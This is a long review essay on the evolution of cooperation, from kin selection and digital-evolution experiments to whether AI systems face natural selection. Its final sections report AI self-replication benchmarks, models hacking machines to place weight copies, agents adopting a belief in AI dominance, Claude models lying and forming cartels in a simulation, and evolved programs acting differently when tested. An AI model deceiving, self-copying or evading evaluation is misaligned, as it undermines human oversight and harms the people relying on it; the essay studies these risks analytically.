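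A mark is also safer when it is hard to separate from the behaviour. A yeast cell, for example, cannot easily appear sticky without being sticky. The program described earlier, which cooperates only with an exact copy of its own text, is safer still, because a mimic with the same text would be the same program.

### Copying errors and cheats

Everything so far assumes that a helper's copies are also helpers. If a replicator consists of *L* symbols, and each is independently miscopied with probability *u*, the whole is copied correctly with probability (1 − *u*)^*L*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 90% for 100 symbols, 37% for 1,000, and about one in 22,000 for 10,000. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that this limits how much information selection can preserve. In the simplest case, a type that leaves *s* times as many copies as its rivals can hold its lead only if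 *s*(1 − *u*)^*L* is greater than 1. If it leaves twice as many copies as its rivals and the error rate is one in a thousand, it can be at most 692 symbols long.

The copying errors most dangerous to cooperation stop a replicator from helping others but leave everything else intact. The result is a cheat, a replicator that takes help without giving any. Such errors are probably more common than errors that create helping, since there are usually far more ways to break a mechanism than to build one.

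Suppose one helper founds a group that grows to a million members, and each time a helper is copied, there is a one in 100,000 chance that the copy is a cheat. About ten cheats will arise this way as the group grows, and each may have descendants. If the members then meet at random, and helping has the same effects on helper and recipient as before, cheats can go from 1% of the group to a majority in 15 generations, while the average number of copies falls from almost 3 to about 1.8. Selection within the group continues to favour cheats as this average falls, because each cheat still leaves more copies than the helpers around it.

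Cancer is the best-known example. A human body contains tens of trillions of cells, nearly all descended from one fertilised egg. They cooperate by dividing only when the body needs more cells and by destroying themselves when badly damaged. Mutations can disable these restraints, and a cell that divides more often than its neighbours leaves more descendants, some of which may acquire further mutations. Selection among cells favours this faster division even though the tumour usually dies with its host. In a few species, such as dogs and Tasmanian devils, cancers have spread from one animal to another and outlived the body in which they began.

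### Bottlenecks and policing

Large animals nevertheless survive for decades, partly because each begins as a single cell. This bottleneck restores relatedness among the animal's cells to 1 in every generation. It also puts cheats in groups of their own, where they have no cooperators to exploit.

Suppose 10% of the cells in a population are cheats, and new groups form from large random samples. Every group then starts with about 10% cheats, and the cheats outgrow the helpers. If a single cell founds each group instead, 90% of the groups consist entirely of helpers and 10% entirely of cheats. Over four generations, each founding helper leaves 81 descendants and each founding cheat leaves 1. Ignoring new mutations, cheats fall from 10% of the population to about 0.14%.

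In 2011, Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues tested this idea with social amoebas, single-celled organisms that gather into a body when food runs out. Some of the cells die to form a stalk that holds up the others as spores. When the researchers repeatedly mixed cells to keep relatedness low, cheats evolved that could destroy the amoebas' ability to form a body. They also measured how often new mutations arise, and concluded that such cheats could not spread if relatedness stayed high. Shulman's proposal to keep replacing emulations with fresh copies of one tested saved state would create the same kind of bottleneck.

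A shared route into the next generation can also align replicators that are not copies of one another. The genes in an animal's body differ, but nearly all of them depend on the same eggs or sperm to be passed on. A gene that makes the body healthier therefore benefits the rest, much as in a common-payoff game. This works because each version of a gene normally has an even chance of getting into any egg or sperm. Some genes have a better than even chance of being passed on. Male mice with one copy of a variant called the t haplotype can pass it to 90% or more of their offspring, even though two copies often cause death or sterility.

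Policing protects cooperation by removing the advantage of cheating. In the running example, a cheat saves 1 copy by not helping. If others detect half of all cheats, a penalty of more than 2 copies outweighs that saving on average, whatever the relatedness. Bodies police their own cells with genes that make damaged cells stop dividing or destroy themselves. Elephants, which have far more cells than people, have about 20 copies of one such gene, whereas people have one.

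Honeybee workers police one another by eating the unfertilised eggs that other workers lay, which would otherwise become males. Because a queen mates with many males, most workers are half-sisters. A worker's relatedness is one quarter to the queen's sons but only one eighth to a half-sister's sons. Genes for eating workers' eggs can therefore spread if this leaves room for more of the queen's sons. Policing also has to be worth the worker's effort, and here it uses little energy overall because the egg is food.

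### The dispute over Hamilton's rule

Hamilton's work led biologists to assess behaviour by inclusive fitness. This measure counts the offspring an individual would have had without its relatives' help, adjusted for the effects of its own behaviour on itself and on others. Effects on others count in proportion to relatedness. By 2010, most researchers of animal societies relied on the idea, but Nowak and colleagues argued that they should give it up.

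They criticized inclusive fitness on both mathematical and biological grounds. Their mathematical argument was that it works only if selection is weak, if effects come from pairs and add up, and if the population has a particular kind of structure. Where these assumptions hold, they said, ordinary calculations of natural selection give the same answer, so inclusive fitness adds nothing. One of their headings reads "Hamilton's rule almost never holds".

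The biological part concerned a popular explanation of why so many ants, bees and wasps have sterile workers. Males in these insects develop from unfertilised eggs, so the relatedness between full sisters is three quarters, while that between a mother and her daughters is only one half. But termites, some shrimps and mole rats are eusocial without this system, and none of the about 70,000 known species of parasitic and related wasps that have it is eusocial. Nowak and colleagues argued that eusociality arises from having a nest that is valuable and easy to defend, and that close relatedness within colonies is a consequence of eusociality.

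Woodford (2019) recounts in *Evaluating inclusive fitness* that 137 biologists signed one of the replies in 2011. They held that inclusive fitness is as general as the genetic theory of natural selection, and had in mind a later, statistical version of Hamilton's rule. To use it, a researcher records how many offspring each individual has and whether it and its partner are helpers, then fits a straight-line relationship to the data. The fitted slopes serve as *b* and *c*. Defined this way, *rb* exceeds *c* exactly when selection has made helping more common.

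An odd feature of this version is that the fitted cost can change sign while the game stays the same. In a stag hunt where partners meet at random and half the population hunts stags, the fitted cost of hunting stags is 1 and selection works against it. If 90% hunt stags, the fitted cost is −0.6 and selection favours it. The rule gets the direction of selection right both times. Birch compares the rule to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election by winning more than 269 electoral votes, which is true but predicts nothing. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen, 2025) similarly argues that the researcher must already know whether the trait increased before fitting the line.

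Birch still thinks the statistical rule is useful for sorting explanations. If selection makes a behaviour more common even though it lowers the performer's lifetime reproduction, the benefits must go disproportionately to others with the same genes, and a good explanation has to account for this. He also notes that both camps accept that selection among relatives occurs.

The disagreement about insects also narrowed. In *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, Liao, Rong and Queller (2015) extended the kind of model Nowak and colleagues had used and found that relatedness does help cause eusociality. Nowak and Allen (2015) replied in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality* that the additions were irrelevant to how eusociality evolved. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) wrote in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and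 Eusociality?* that the critics now meant only that other factors decide which species become eusocial when relatedness is high and constant. Hamilton's rule already implies this, since *b* and *c* are the only other quantities in it. A defensible nest, for example, could matter because it makes helping more productive.

Van Veelen answers the mathematical dispute with a family of rules, each suited to a different way in which behaviour affects reproduction. The original rule is right for help with independent, additive effects, while the stag hunt needs the extra term. Every rule gives the right direction of change when a researcher fits it to data, so correctness is no reason to prefer one. A better reason is that a rule's benefits and costs stay the same as the population changes. Van Veelen concludes that biologists should ask which version of Hamilton's rule fits the behaviour they are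 studying, rather than whether the rule holds. This seems the most useful way to settle the dispute, because it keeps the simple rule for the cases it describes and explains why it misleads in others.

Biologists still disagree about how to credit offspring to individuals. Fromhage and Jennions proposed "folk inclusive fitness", which adds the effects of social partners' behaviour back into an individual's total. In November 2026, Wild and West objected that this counts some offspring twice, once for the helper and once for the recipient. The choice of method does not affect the calculation above, which compares the number of copies helpers and non-helpers leave.

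## Whether self-replicating programs evolve cooperation

In the models of the previous section, altruism spreads only when helpers meet other helpers more often than they would by chance. Those models fix in advance what help is worth and how replicators copy themselves. Experiments with evolving programs can fix less of this and still control who meets whom. Most of them agree with the models, but *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent exception. Its programs met strangers at random, had no memory of earlier meetings, and still evolved to leave one another's energy alone.

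### Parasites and cheats in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) described Tierra, a simulated computer populated by programs that copy themselves. Ray used a simulated computer partly because programs evolving on a real one might become viruses that would be hard to eradicate. He started with one handwritten program of 80 instructions in a memory that could hold 60,000. Each program had its own simulated processor and could not write to another program's memory.

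Programs could still run each other's code. A jump instruction in Tierra gives a short pattern instead of an address, and the processor moves to the nearest match, which may lie inside a neighbouring program. The first program could only copy itself, but copying errors soon produced parasites, which were short programs that lacked copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Hosts immune to these parasites followed, and then hyper-parasites, which took over the processors of parasites that tried to run their code.

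According to Ray's notes on *social hyper-parasites*, the hyper-parasites then drove the parasites extinct, leaving a population of closely related programs. Programs that could copy themselves only in groups soon dominated it. One of these, 61 instructions long, jumped to a pattern at the end of its code instead of the beginning, which worked only if a similar program lay next to it in memory. Cheats then evolved that sat between two such neighbours and captured the processor as it passed from one to the other, just long enough to get themselves copied.

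Ray attributed the social programs to the high relatedness that preceded them. That is plausible, but he only observed the sequence and did not vary relatedness. It is also unclear whether the social programs gave anything up. They may have been more like stag hunters, which need a partner of the same kind, than altruists.

### Helping relatives and strangers

Avida, a later system of the same type, allows experimenters to control how programs choose whom to help. In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2011) had several methods of choosing compete, based on kinship, genetic similarity, or a visible mark like the green beard. Selection favoured whichever available method most accurately picked out other carriers of the altruism gene. Kinship mattered only as a clue to who carried the gene. Populations that had been helping relatives switched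 to helping genetically similar programs once they could sense the similarity, according to MSUToday's *New MSU research sheds light on how we become altruistic*.

Dying for others is an extreme form of help. *Suicidal selection* (2019) reports that programmed cell death can evolve in Avida through kin selection alone, in experiments with 30 populations per treatment and about 2,000 generations. Earlier work by the same group suggested that the definition of kin must be neither so broad that cheats share the benefit nor so narrow that carriers with a few mutations miss out.

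Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, ran the most direct test, using simulated robots. Groups of eight robots pushed food items towards a white wall. Each robot's small neural network, with 33 evolvable connections, determined whether it kept the reward for delivering an item or gave it to the other seven. The robots could not remember or recognise one another. Robots with higher scores contributed more offspring to the next generation, which always had 200 groups.

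The researchers set relatedness by cloning. In a group with seven clones of one robot and one outsider, for example, 42 of the 56 ways to pick a robot and a partner give two clones, so *r* is 0.75. They tested five levels of relatedness with each of five ratios of cost to benefit, running each combination 20 times for 500 generations. Sharing became common when *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and rare when *r* was smaller. When the two were equal, about half the items were shared, with wide variation between populations. Unrelated robots shared almost nothing, even when an item was worth 100 times as much to the other seven together as to the robot that kept it.

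This is good evidence that Hamilton's rule can hold when the genetics are complicated. Simple derivations of the rule assume that mutations have small effects and act independently, but here many mutations had large effects, and in nearly 60% of cases a mutation's effect depended on another gene. However, Waibel and colleagues designed the rewards so that costs and benefits simply added together, which is the case where the rule works best.

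*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) found the same contrast with pairs of robots that could not remember the past. In all ten simulations with random partners, the robots became good foragers but hardly ever helped. They avoided their partners, so they helped even less than they would have by accident. Robots paired with their own clones helped a great deal.

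A selection program outside the simulated arena copied these robots in proportion to their scores. The robots did not copy themselves, so a robot's treatment of its partner could change either robot's score but could not interfere with the copying.

### Copying that starts from random code

Programs that copy themselves can arise without a handwritten ancestor. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, filled a "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. In each round they joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and cut the result back into two. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and these do simple things such as moving a read or write position, copying a byte from one position to the other, or jumping back to the start of a loop. The experiment has no scores or rewards.

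A loop can copy a whole string over its neighbour by copying one byte, moving both positions forward and repeating. If a string acquires such a loop by accident, it becomes a copier, and after one round there are two. Copiers took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in about 40% of 1,000 runs. A new copier is easily lost because its partner may overwrite it first. When the researchers planted one handwritten copier in a random soup, copiers took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time.

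Agüera y Arcas and colleagues thought that copiers arose mainly because programs kept rewriting themselves and each other. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the earlier paper, revised this account. It used a detector that recognises a copier when it first appears rather than after it has taken over. Interacting programs produced a copier after about 5 million programs on average, compared with 29 million for strings of uniformly random bytes and 450,000 for strings in which half the bytes were instructions. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find a copier, though a copier cannot spread without it.

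The minimum length of a self-replicating program also seems to affect whether one arises from random code. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest one that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose from random code.

Programs continue to evolve new ways of copying themselves after the first copiers appear. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) used 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, a real processor. They let programs that solved an arithmetic task interact more often. The first successful copiers needed all 32 bytes for copying, so the number of solved tasks fell as these copiers spread. Later copiers used a single block-copy instruction and a few bytes to set it up, which left room for code that solved tasks.

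In a minority of runs, programs also evolved to behave differently in the researchers' tests than in real encounters. They stopped early in tests, where running time counted against them, by using a register that always held zero in real encounters and usually held another number in tests. Program equilibria based on simulation, such as the one with ϵGroundedFairBot, depend on programs being unable to tell the two apart.

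### A prisoner's dilemma in machine code

In these soups, a copier spreads by erasing whatever string it meets. Jha and colleagues added energy, which programs can also take from one another. Their population consists of 16,384 programs, each starting as 32 random bytes of Z80 code. A program can hold up to 255 units of energy, receives 24 each round, and uses 1 for every instruction it runs.

Two programs meet in a shared 64-byte memory, where both run at once and either can overwrite the other. The chance that a program runs the next instruction equals its share of the pair's energy. If one program has 150 units of energy and the other has 50, the first runs three out of four instructions on average.

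The researchers added an instruction called STEAL, which removes a certain amount of energy from the partner but delivers only 80% of it to the thief. The rest is lost. Suppose that a theft takes 8 units and that copying takes 11 instructions, the length of an efficient handwritten copier. One round then changes a program's energy as follows:

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
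| **Program does not steal** | 24 − 11 = 13 | 24 − 11 − 8 = 5 |
| **Program steals** | 24 − 11 + 6.4 = 19.4 | 24 − 11 + 6.4 − 8 = 11.4 |

Stealing gains the thief 6.4 extra units whatever the partner does, but if both steal, each gains 11.4 instead of 13. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It also meets the condition that two cooperators gain more in total (26 units) than a thief and its victim (24.4).

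A program that refrains from stealing gives up 6.4 units of energy so that its partner can keep 8. If energy translated directly into copies, Hamilton's rule would favour restraint only when relatedness exceeded 6.4/8, or 0.8. Random pairing makes relatedness zero, so theft should take over.

In runs of 6 million rounds with random pairing, however, theft stayed rare, whether the researchers fixed the amount stolen or let programs set it themselves.

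Jha and colleagues use "cooperative" narrowly, for programs that do not steal energy while copying themselves. These programs still reproduce by overwriting their partners, so one could do this to every unrelated program it met and still count as cooperative. The researchers acknowledge this, and reply correctly that energy left in the partner's half of the memory remains available for later computation. However, the partner may have been overwritten and be unable to use it.

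### Why theft stays rare

The payoff table measures energy, but selection depends on how many copies a program makes. Jha and colleagues argue that theft hurts copying because it destroys energy that both programs run on. They say a pair with less energy runs more slowly, which leaves more time for damaging mutations. Programs that don't steal can also save energy. Saving 13 units a round, a program needs 18 rounds to go from 24 units to the maximum of 255. It then gets about 91% of the steps when paired with a program that has 24.

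One recorded encounter shows how a thief can lose. The thief started with 157 units and its partner with 200. The thief stole 16 units, and the partner overwrote the first of its STEAL instructions. The thief's second STEAL instruction put it ahead by 179 units to 165. But when the thief's processor looped back to the start of its code, the overwritten bytes sent it to a halt instruction. The partner then copied itself over the thief. By the end, the thief's half of the memory held 177 units and the partner's held 127, but both halves contained the partner's code.

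To find out which feature of the system matters, the researchers built a much simpler model. A thousand agents, each of which always cooperates or always defects, meet at random and keep their energy from round to round. Mutual cooperation earns each agent 2 units and mutual defection loses each 0.5. If only one defects, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. In every encounter one agent's strategy replaces the other's, and an agent's chance of winning equals its share of the pair's energy. The result depends on the order of events:

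| Order of events | Result |
|---|---|
| Play, compare energy, replace | Defectors take over |
| Compare energy, play, replace | Cooperators take over |
| Compare energy, replace, play | Cooperators take over |

Suppose a defector and a cooperator both start with 10 units. If they play before the comparison, the defector has 13.5 units and the cooperator has 8, and the defector wins 63% of the time. If the comparison comes first, each wins half the time, so defecting in that encounter doesn't help the defector replace its partner.

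This explains why defectors lose their advantage, but not why cooperators gain one. Cooperators probably gain one because energy stays in place when one strategy replaces another, so the winning strategy ends up with both agents' energy. The winner's outcome therefore depends on the pair's total. Against a cooperator, that total is 4 if the winner cooperates and 1.5 if it defects. Against a defector, the total is 1.5 if the winner cooperates and −1 if it defects. Cooperating is worth 2.5 more in both cases, as it would be for two players who each wanted to raise the total.

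When replacement comes before play, every game is between two copies. That is complete assortment, even though the agents originally met at random.

The same reasoning applies to the machine-code programs. A thief that then overwrites its partner has taken 8 units of energy from what will become its own copy and kept only 6.4. Theft therefore benefits the thief only if it makes the thief more likely to replace its partner, now or in later encounters, or if neither program replaces the other. Jha and colleagues describe their result as cooperation without assortment. This is accurate about which programs meet, but the energy a program leaves with its partner may end up with the program's own offspring.

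In another version of the model, agents inherited the order of events along with their strategy. Cooperators took over when mutual defection reduced the agents' energy or left it unchanged. Even when each agent gained 1 unit from mutual defection, cooperators kept a substantial share of the population.

### Mutation, waste and starvation

Another possible explanation is that mutations keep breaking the STEAL instruction. The instruction is two bytes long, so only about one random program in 2,100 contains it, and a change to either byte destroys it. To test this explanation, the researchers switched mutation off. They planted working copiers in 1% of a random soup, separately planted STEAL in 1%, and ran the population for a million rounds. Without mutation, thieves survived instead of dying out but stayed below 20% of the population, so mutation cannot be the whole explanation.

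The amount of energy that theft wastes does not explain much either. In another set of runs, the researchers shortened STEAL to a single byte, which made it easier to evolve and harder to break. They then varied how much each theft took and what fraction the thief received. Thieves averaged 21% of the population when they received a quarter of what they took, and 20% when they received 95%. The amount taken made more difference, but with no clear trend:

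| Energy taken per theft | Average share of thieves |
|---|---|
| 4 | 11% |
| 8 | 17% |
| 16 | 31% |
| 24 | 8% |
| 32 | 23% |
| 64 | 30% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that greedy thieves starve. If they did, the largest thefts should have been the rarest, but thieves were almost as common at 64 units as at 16. In the mutation-free runs, theft fell sharply when the amount taken rose from 16 to 32, which fits the idea better.

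The paper also has a proof that thieves starve, but it covers few cases. It assumes that a thief steals with each of the 11 instructions it needs for copying, and that this uses up the pair's 48 units. If each theft takes δ units, the condition is

48 < 11(1 + 0.2δ),

which requires δ to be above 16.8. The proof therefore does not apply to thefts of 8. It also allows a thief to take energy that its partner does not have. Eleven thefts of 17 units come to 187, but the partner in the proof starts with 24. If a thief can take only what is there, it wastes at most a fifth of those 24 units, or 4.8, and the pair has plenty left for copying.

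In one variant that Jha and colleagues tested, theft did become common in much of the population. The program with more energy always ran first, programs could give energy away as well as steal it, and each transfer was fixed at 16 units. Theft did not become common when the researchers chose at random which program ran first. This fits the simple model, since theft is worth more when energy decides which program can overwrite the other. When the researchers took the energy for each operation from the program whose memory it used, rather than the program that ran it, giving spread instead. Restraint among these programs evidently depends on quite specific rules.

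### Uneven energy and joint tasks

Except for the variant with giving, the experiments described so far paired programs at random from the whole population. Jha and colleagues also placed programs on a grid where each could meet only its four immediate neighbours. When the energy supply was the same everywhere, theft stayed rare under both arrangements. Local meetings produced programs that were more alike and had more elaborate structure, by a measure based on how well their code compresses.

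Local meetings mattered much more when some places received more energy than others. Under random pairing, the population got stuck with simple copiers that had little energy. On the grid, efficient copiers appeared in the rich areas and later spread into the poor ones, and the population ended with far more energy.

Local meetings bring relatives together, but they also keep a program's offspring in the rich area where the program evolved. Either effect could explain the result. The comparison is of energy and complexity, so it also does not show that neighbours stole less from each other than strangers did.

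In the last set of experiments, programs had to earn most of their energy by doing arithmetic. Each could do a solo task, adding a constant to its own input, or a joint task, adding its partner's input to its own. Each earned 120 units if both solved the solo task and 144 if both solved the joint task. If they solved different tasks, the solo solver earned 168 and the joint solver 48. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and the programs came to favour the joint task. Theft increased for a while and then declined.

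This is perhaps the paper's best evidence for cooperation in the ordinary sense, because cooperating here involves more than leaving a partner alone. Inheriting the partner's energy would help less here. Ignoring the limit on how much a program can hold, the pair's total is 288 if both solve the joint task, 240 if both solve the solo task, and 216 if they differ, so a program that counted both balances as its own would still face a stag hunt. Local meetings did make joint solutions more common. Joint solutions became much rarer when programs had to find their own way of communicating their inputs.

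### Telling energy from hidden assortment

The restraint among randomly paired programs thus has two main explanations. Theft may interfere with the thief's own copying by wasting the energy both programs run on. Alternatively, restraint may spread because the energy a program leaves with its partner often goes to its own copy.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving each new copy, at the end of each round, the energy left for another copy chosen at random. A program could then no longer benefit its own offspring by not stealing, but theft would still waste energy and slow the pair down. If theft remained rare, the first explanation would be enough, whereas if it spread, restraint must have depended on benefits to copies.

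The reverse experiment would leave each copy's energy in place but give both partners the same chance of running the next instruction, regardless of their energy. The variant with random running order came close to this, but it used local meetings, where partners are often relatives. It would also help to record how similar the two programs are at each theft, because copying happens during the encounter, and programs that were unrelated when they met may share much of their code by the time one steals from the other.

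## Whether AI systems are subject to natural selection

Selection clearly acted on the programs in these experiments, because they copied themselves, with errors, in a limited space. By contrast, companies train commercial AI systems, customers choose among them, and operators start and stop copies as demand changes. If selection acts on these systems anyway, what biologists know about relatedness and cheats helps predict how they will treat one another, but otherwise that knowledge is only an analogy.

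In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin named three conditions for selection: members of a population differ (variation), new members resemble those they come from (inheritance), and some variants leave more copies than others. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) adds a stricter version from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which the trait itself must help cause the extra copying. Suppose the more cooperative of two AI assistants is also cheaper, and customers choose it for its price. Cooperative assistants become more common, but selection has acted on price, so the next cheap assistant may not cooperate at all.

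### Four things that get copied

Whether AI meets the conditions depends on what counts as a copy:

| What gets copied | Variation | Inheritance | Unequal copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Yes | Yes, through reused data, code and designs | Yes, mostly because developers and buyers choose |
| Running instances of one model | Only in instructions and memory | Exact for the weights, patchy for the rest | Yes |
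| Ideas passed between agents | Yes | Partial | Yes, in experiments |
| Systems that copy themselves unaided | Only in tiny models | Yes | Only in tiny models |

A new model version resembles earlier ones even when its developer trains it from scratch, because developers reuse what worked before. They also borrow from rivals. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that this borrowing mixes lines of descent and weakens selection, as do large redesigns that replace many features at once. Model versions therefore meet the three conditions for natural selection, but less neatly than animals do.

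Instances of one model all have the same weights, so selection among them can act only on their instructions and stored notes. An instance that starts helpers may pass some of its instructions to them, and one that writes notes may influence whichever instance reads them next. In both cases the text has a line of descent, and the model is more like the cell that a virus needs to multiply.

### Hendrycks's argument

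Hendrycks argues that selection will shape AI whether or not anyone intends it to. His argument has six steps:

1. AI agents will vary, because companies, armies and individuals want different things from them.
2. Later agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers and other agents will copy, modify or imitate them.
3. Some agents will spread more than others. Useful ones will, but so will those that only seem useful or that are hard to switch off.
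4. Selection will therefore act on AI, and competition between companies and between countries may make it stronger than any safety measures.
5. Selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and its known exceptions will not protect people.
6. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish, and people could lose control of those that are more capable than they are.

Steps 1 to 3 are easy to accept. They also require little, since Hendrycks's examples of things that meet the conditions include car designs, languages and musical genres. Most of the argument depends on steps 4 and 5.

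For step 4, Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options and should earn more on average, so competitors will copy it. He also points to a trend of developers giving up transparency for better performance. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect, but the systems that replaced such programs taught themselves and are much harder to understand.

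"Selfish" in step 5 describes behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, intentionally or not. Hendrycks also applies the word to AI systems that help one another but not people. His conclusion therefore allows for close cooperation among AI systems, which he partly expects. They might trade favours with one another, while people would have little to offer systems far more capable than themselves. He says kin selection would make AI systems "nepotistic toward one another, not toward us".

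This last claim needs more support than he gives it. He also states Hamilton's rule the wrong way round, apparently by a slip. Hendrycks observes that people are more closely related to cows than to AI systems but, as with Washburn's fallacy, the relevant measure is similarity relative to the competing population. If AI systems compete mainly with people, any two of them are more alike than average, and the argument has some force. If they compete mainly with one another, the features they all share do not count towards relatedness, and only closer ties, such as running the same model, could favour helping.

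### Developers as breeders

One objection to step 4 is that developers choose which systems to build and release. Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domestic animals. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, often by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Dogs meet all three conditions because they vary, inherit their traits and leave unequal numbers of offspring, yet this selection has produced the opposite of selfishness. The conditions therefore cover selection by breeders as well as blind selection. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks shows that AI will undergo selection in this broad sense, but then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

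They acknowledge that breeding doesn't guarantee safety, because some breeders want fighting dogs and some armies will want lethal machines. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

Hendrycks anticipated the objection. He argued that competition mostly determines developers' choices, so a developer that rejects a profitable but selfish system may lose to one that accepts it. He also argued that training can reward systems for looking good to their evaluators instead of being good, and that it may be too late to withdraw a system once people depend on it.

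Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also make a technology safer. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and regulators and courts punish airlines that neglect it. Nuclear power also became safer as it developed. They concede that AI has a much wider range of uses than a reactor and is harder to inspect, but note that people bred crops and animals for millennia without knowing about genes.

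Their answer on deception is less complete. They argue that a system that hides its selfishness to pass its developer's tests must already be selfish, so the hiding can't explain how selection made it selfish. This argument counters accounts that depend on scheming systems, but it doesn't address the possibility that evaluators keep rewarding answers that merely match their own mistaken beliefs, which requires no scheming.

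A recent case supports both sides. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how Anthropic trained Claude models to withstand hostile agents. In a simulated business competition, Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this partly to the new training and partly to other training for business tasks. When it left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Competitive training had produced traits that nobody had asked for, and Anthropic was able to remove them only because the behaviour was visible.

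Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could evolve the traits he fears if they "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), in which Boudry returns to the subject, calls Darwinian selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish creatures, in computers as much as in nature. The two sides still disagree about who controls the copying, and for how long. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues recommend that people keep absolute control over copying, partly because evolving AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design rather than through lucky mutations.

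### Exact copies

Another objection is that computers copy model weights without error, so selection has no variation to act on. Hendrycks replies that inheritance requires only resemblance, so fine-tuning or imitating a model is enough. He adds that an agent creating others would have reason to make them slightly different from itself, because exact copies would all share any weakness a rival found in one of them.

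*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) shows that tiny language models can evolve. Most had between about ten thousand and a million parameters, while the smallest ordinary language models have hundreds of millions. In a population of 100 that made many copying errors, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations, because accurate copiers left more offspring that worked. Selection did not always help the population. In an earlier run that rewarded speed alone, a fast mutant whose offspring were sterile took 99 of the 100 parental places, and the population died out in the next generation.

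Other results suggest that evolving systems won't necessarily keep themselves varied. Hintze tested four mutation rates on populations of tiny models that passed on their weights with random changes. At the highest rate, most of the 100 populations died out, but in 12 the models evolved to copy themselves exactly and stopped changing. An exact copier never has broken offspring, so it outcompetes the others in the short run even though its descendants can no longer adapt. When Hintze barred exact copies from reproducing, all 80 further populations died out. Hendrycks suggests that an agent with foresight might still choose to make varied copies, but selection did not produce that choice in these experiments.

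Perfect copying would at least stop mutations from turning helpers into cheats, but when copying is imperfect, traits that nothing selects for can decay. One of Hintze's lineages carried 100 facts that had no effect on its success. After 300 steps, 26 of them contained errors, and the model could answer only 84 of the 100 questions. Cooperation might decay in the same way among AI systems that copied themselves imperfectly and gained nothing by cooperating.

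Evolution of this kind is a long way off for large models. The smallest model in the Qwen3 family, with 600 million parameters, could train a successor in two or three days, but on standard tests the successor beat guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. Hintze estimates that producing a population of 100 somewhat better copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

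### Whether models can copy themselves

Going feral would require a model to copy itself without human help, and several groups have tested whether models can. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of tests for the component skills. They concluded that models were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly. The AI Security Institute, the British government body where they worked, reported that the best model had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of 20 when given only the hardest versions. No model passed the identity checks that banks require.

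Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), found significant obstacles to persistent replication, including models' difficulty in keeping track of what they were doing. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a LessWrong post about an earlier experiment, notes that the systems in that experiment copied themselves but fell short of the threshold for autonomous replication set by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

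The figures have since risen sharply. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, measured how often a model could place a working copy on another machine that had a known kind of weakness:

| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% |
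| GPT-5 | 0% |

The copies could go on to make further copies. But Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were copying the published weights of Qwen, not their own. When Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds, the copy is a Qwen model, which does not inherit Claude's skill and would probably succeed much less often. When Qwen copies itself, its weights pass to the next generation unchanged. These tests therefore demonstrate copying but not inherited differences, and natural selection needs both. They also took place on machines set up for the purpose, so they do not show how long a copy would last if someone tried to remove it.

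### Ideas that pass between agents

Ideas vary much more easily than weights. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead agents to spread them after adopting them. Some were harmless, such as a love of whales, and others were harmful, such as the belief that AI should dominate people. The harmful ideas generally spread less well. DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model adopted the belief in AI dominance, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but currently limited.

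An idea can spread even if most agents who encounter it don't adopt it. If it passes on in a fraction *p* of meetings, the number of carriers grows as long as each carrier meets more than 1/*p* new agents, so seven meetings per carrier are enough when *p* is 16%.

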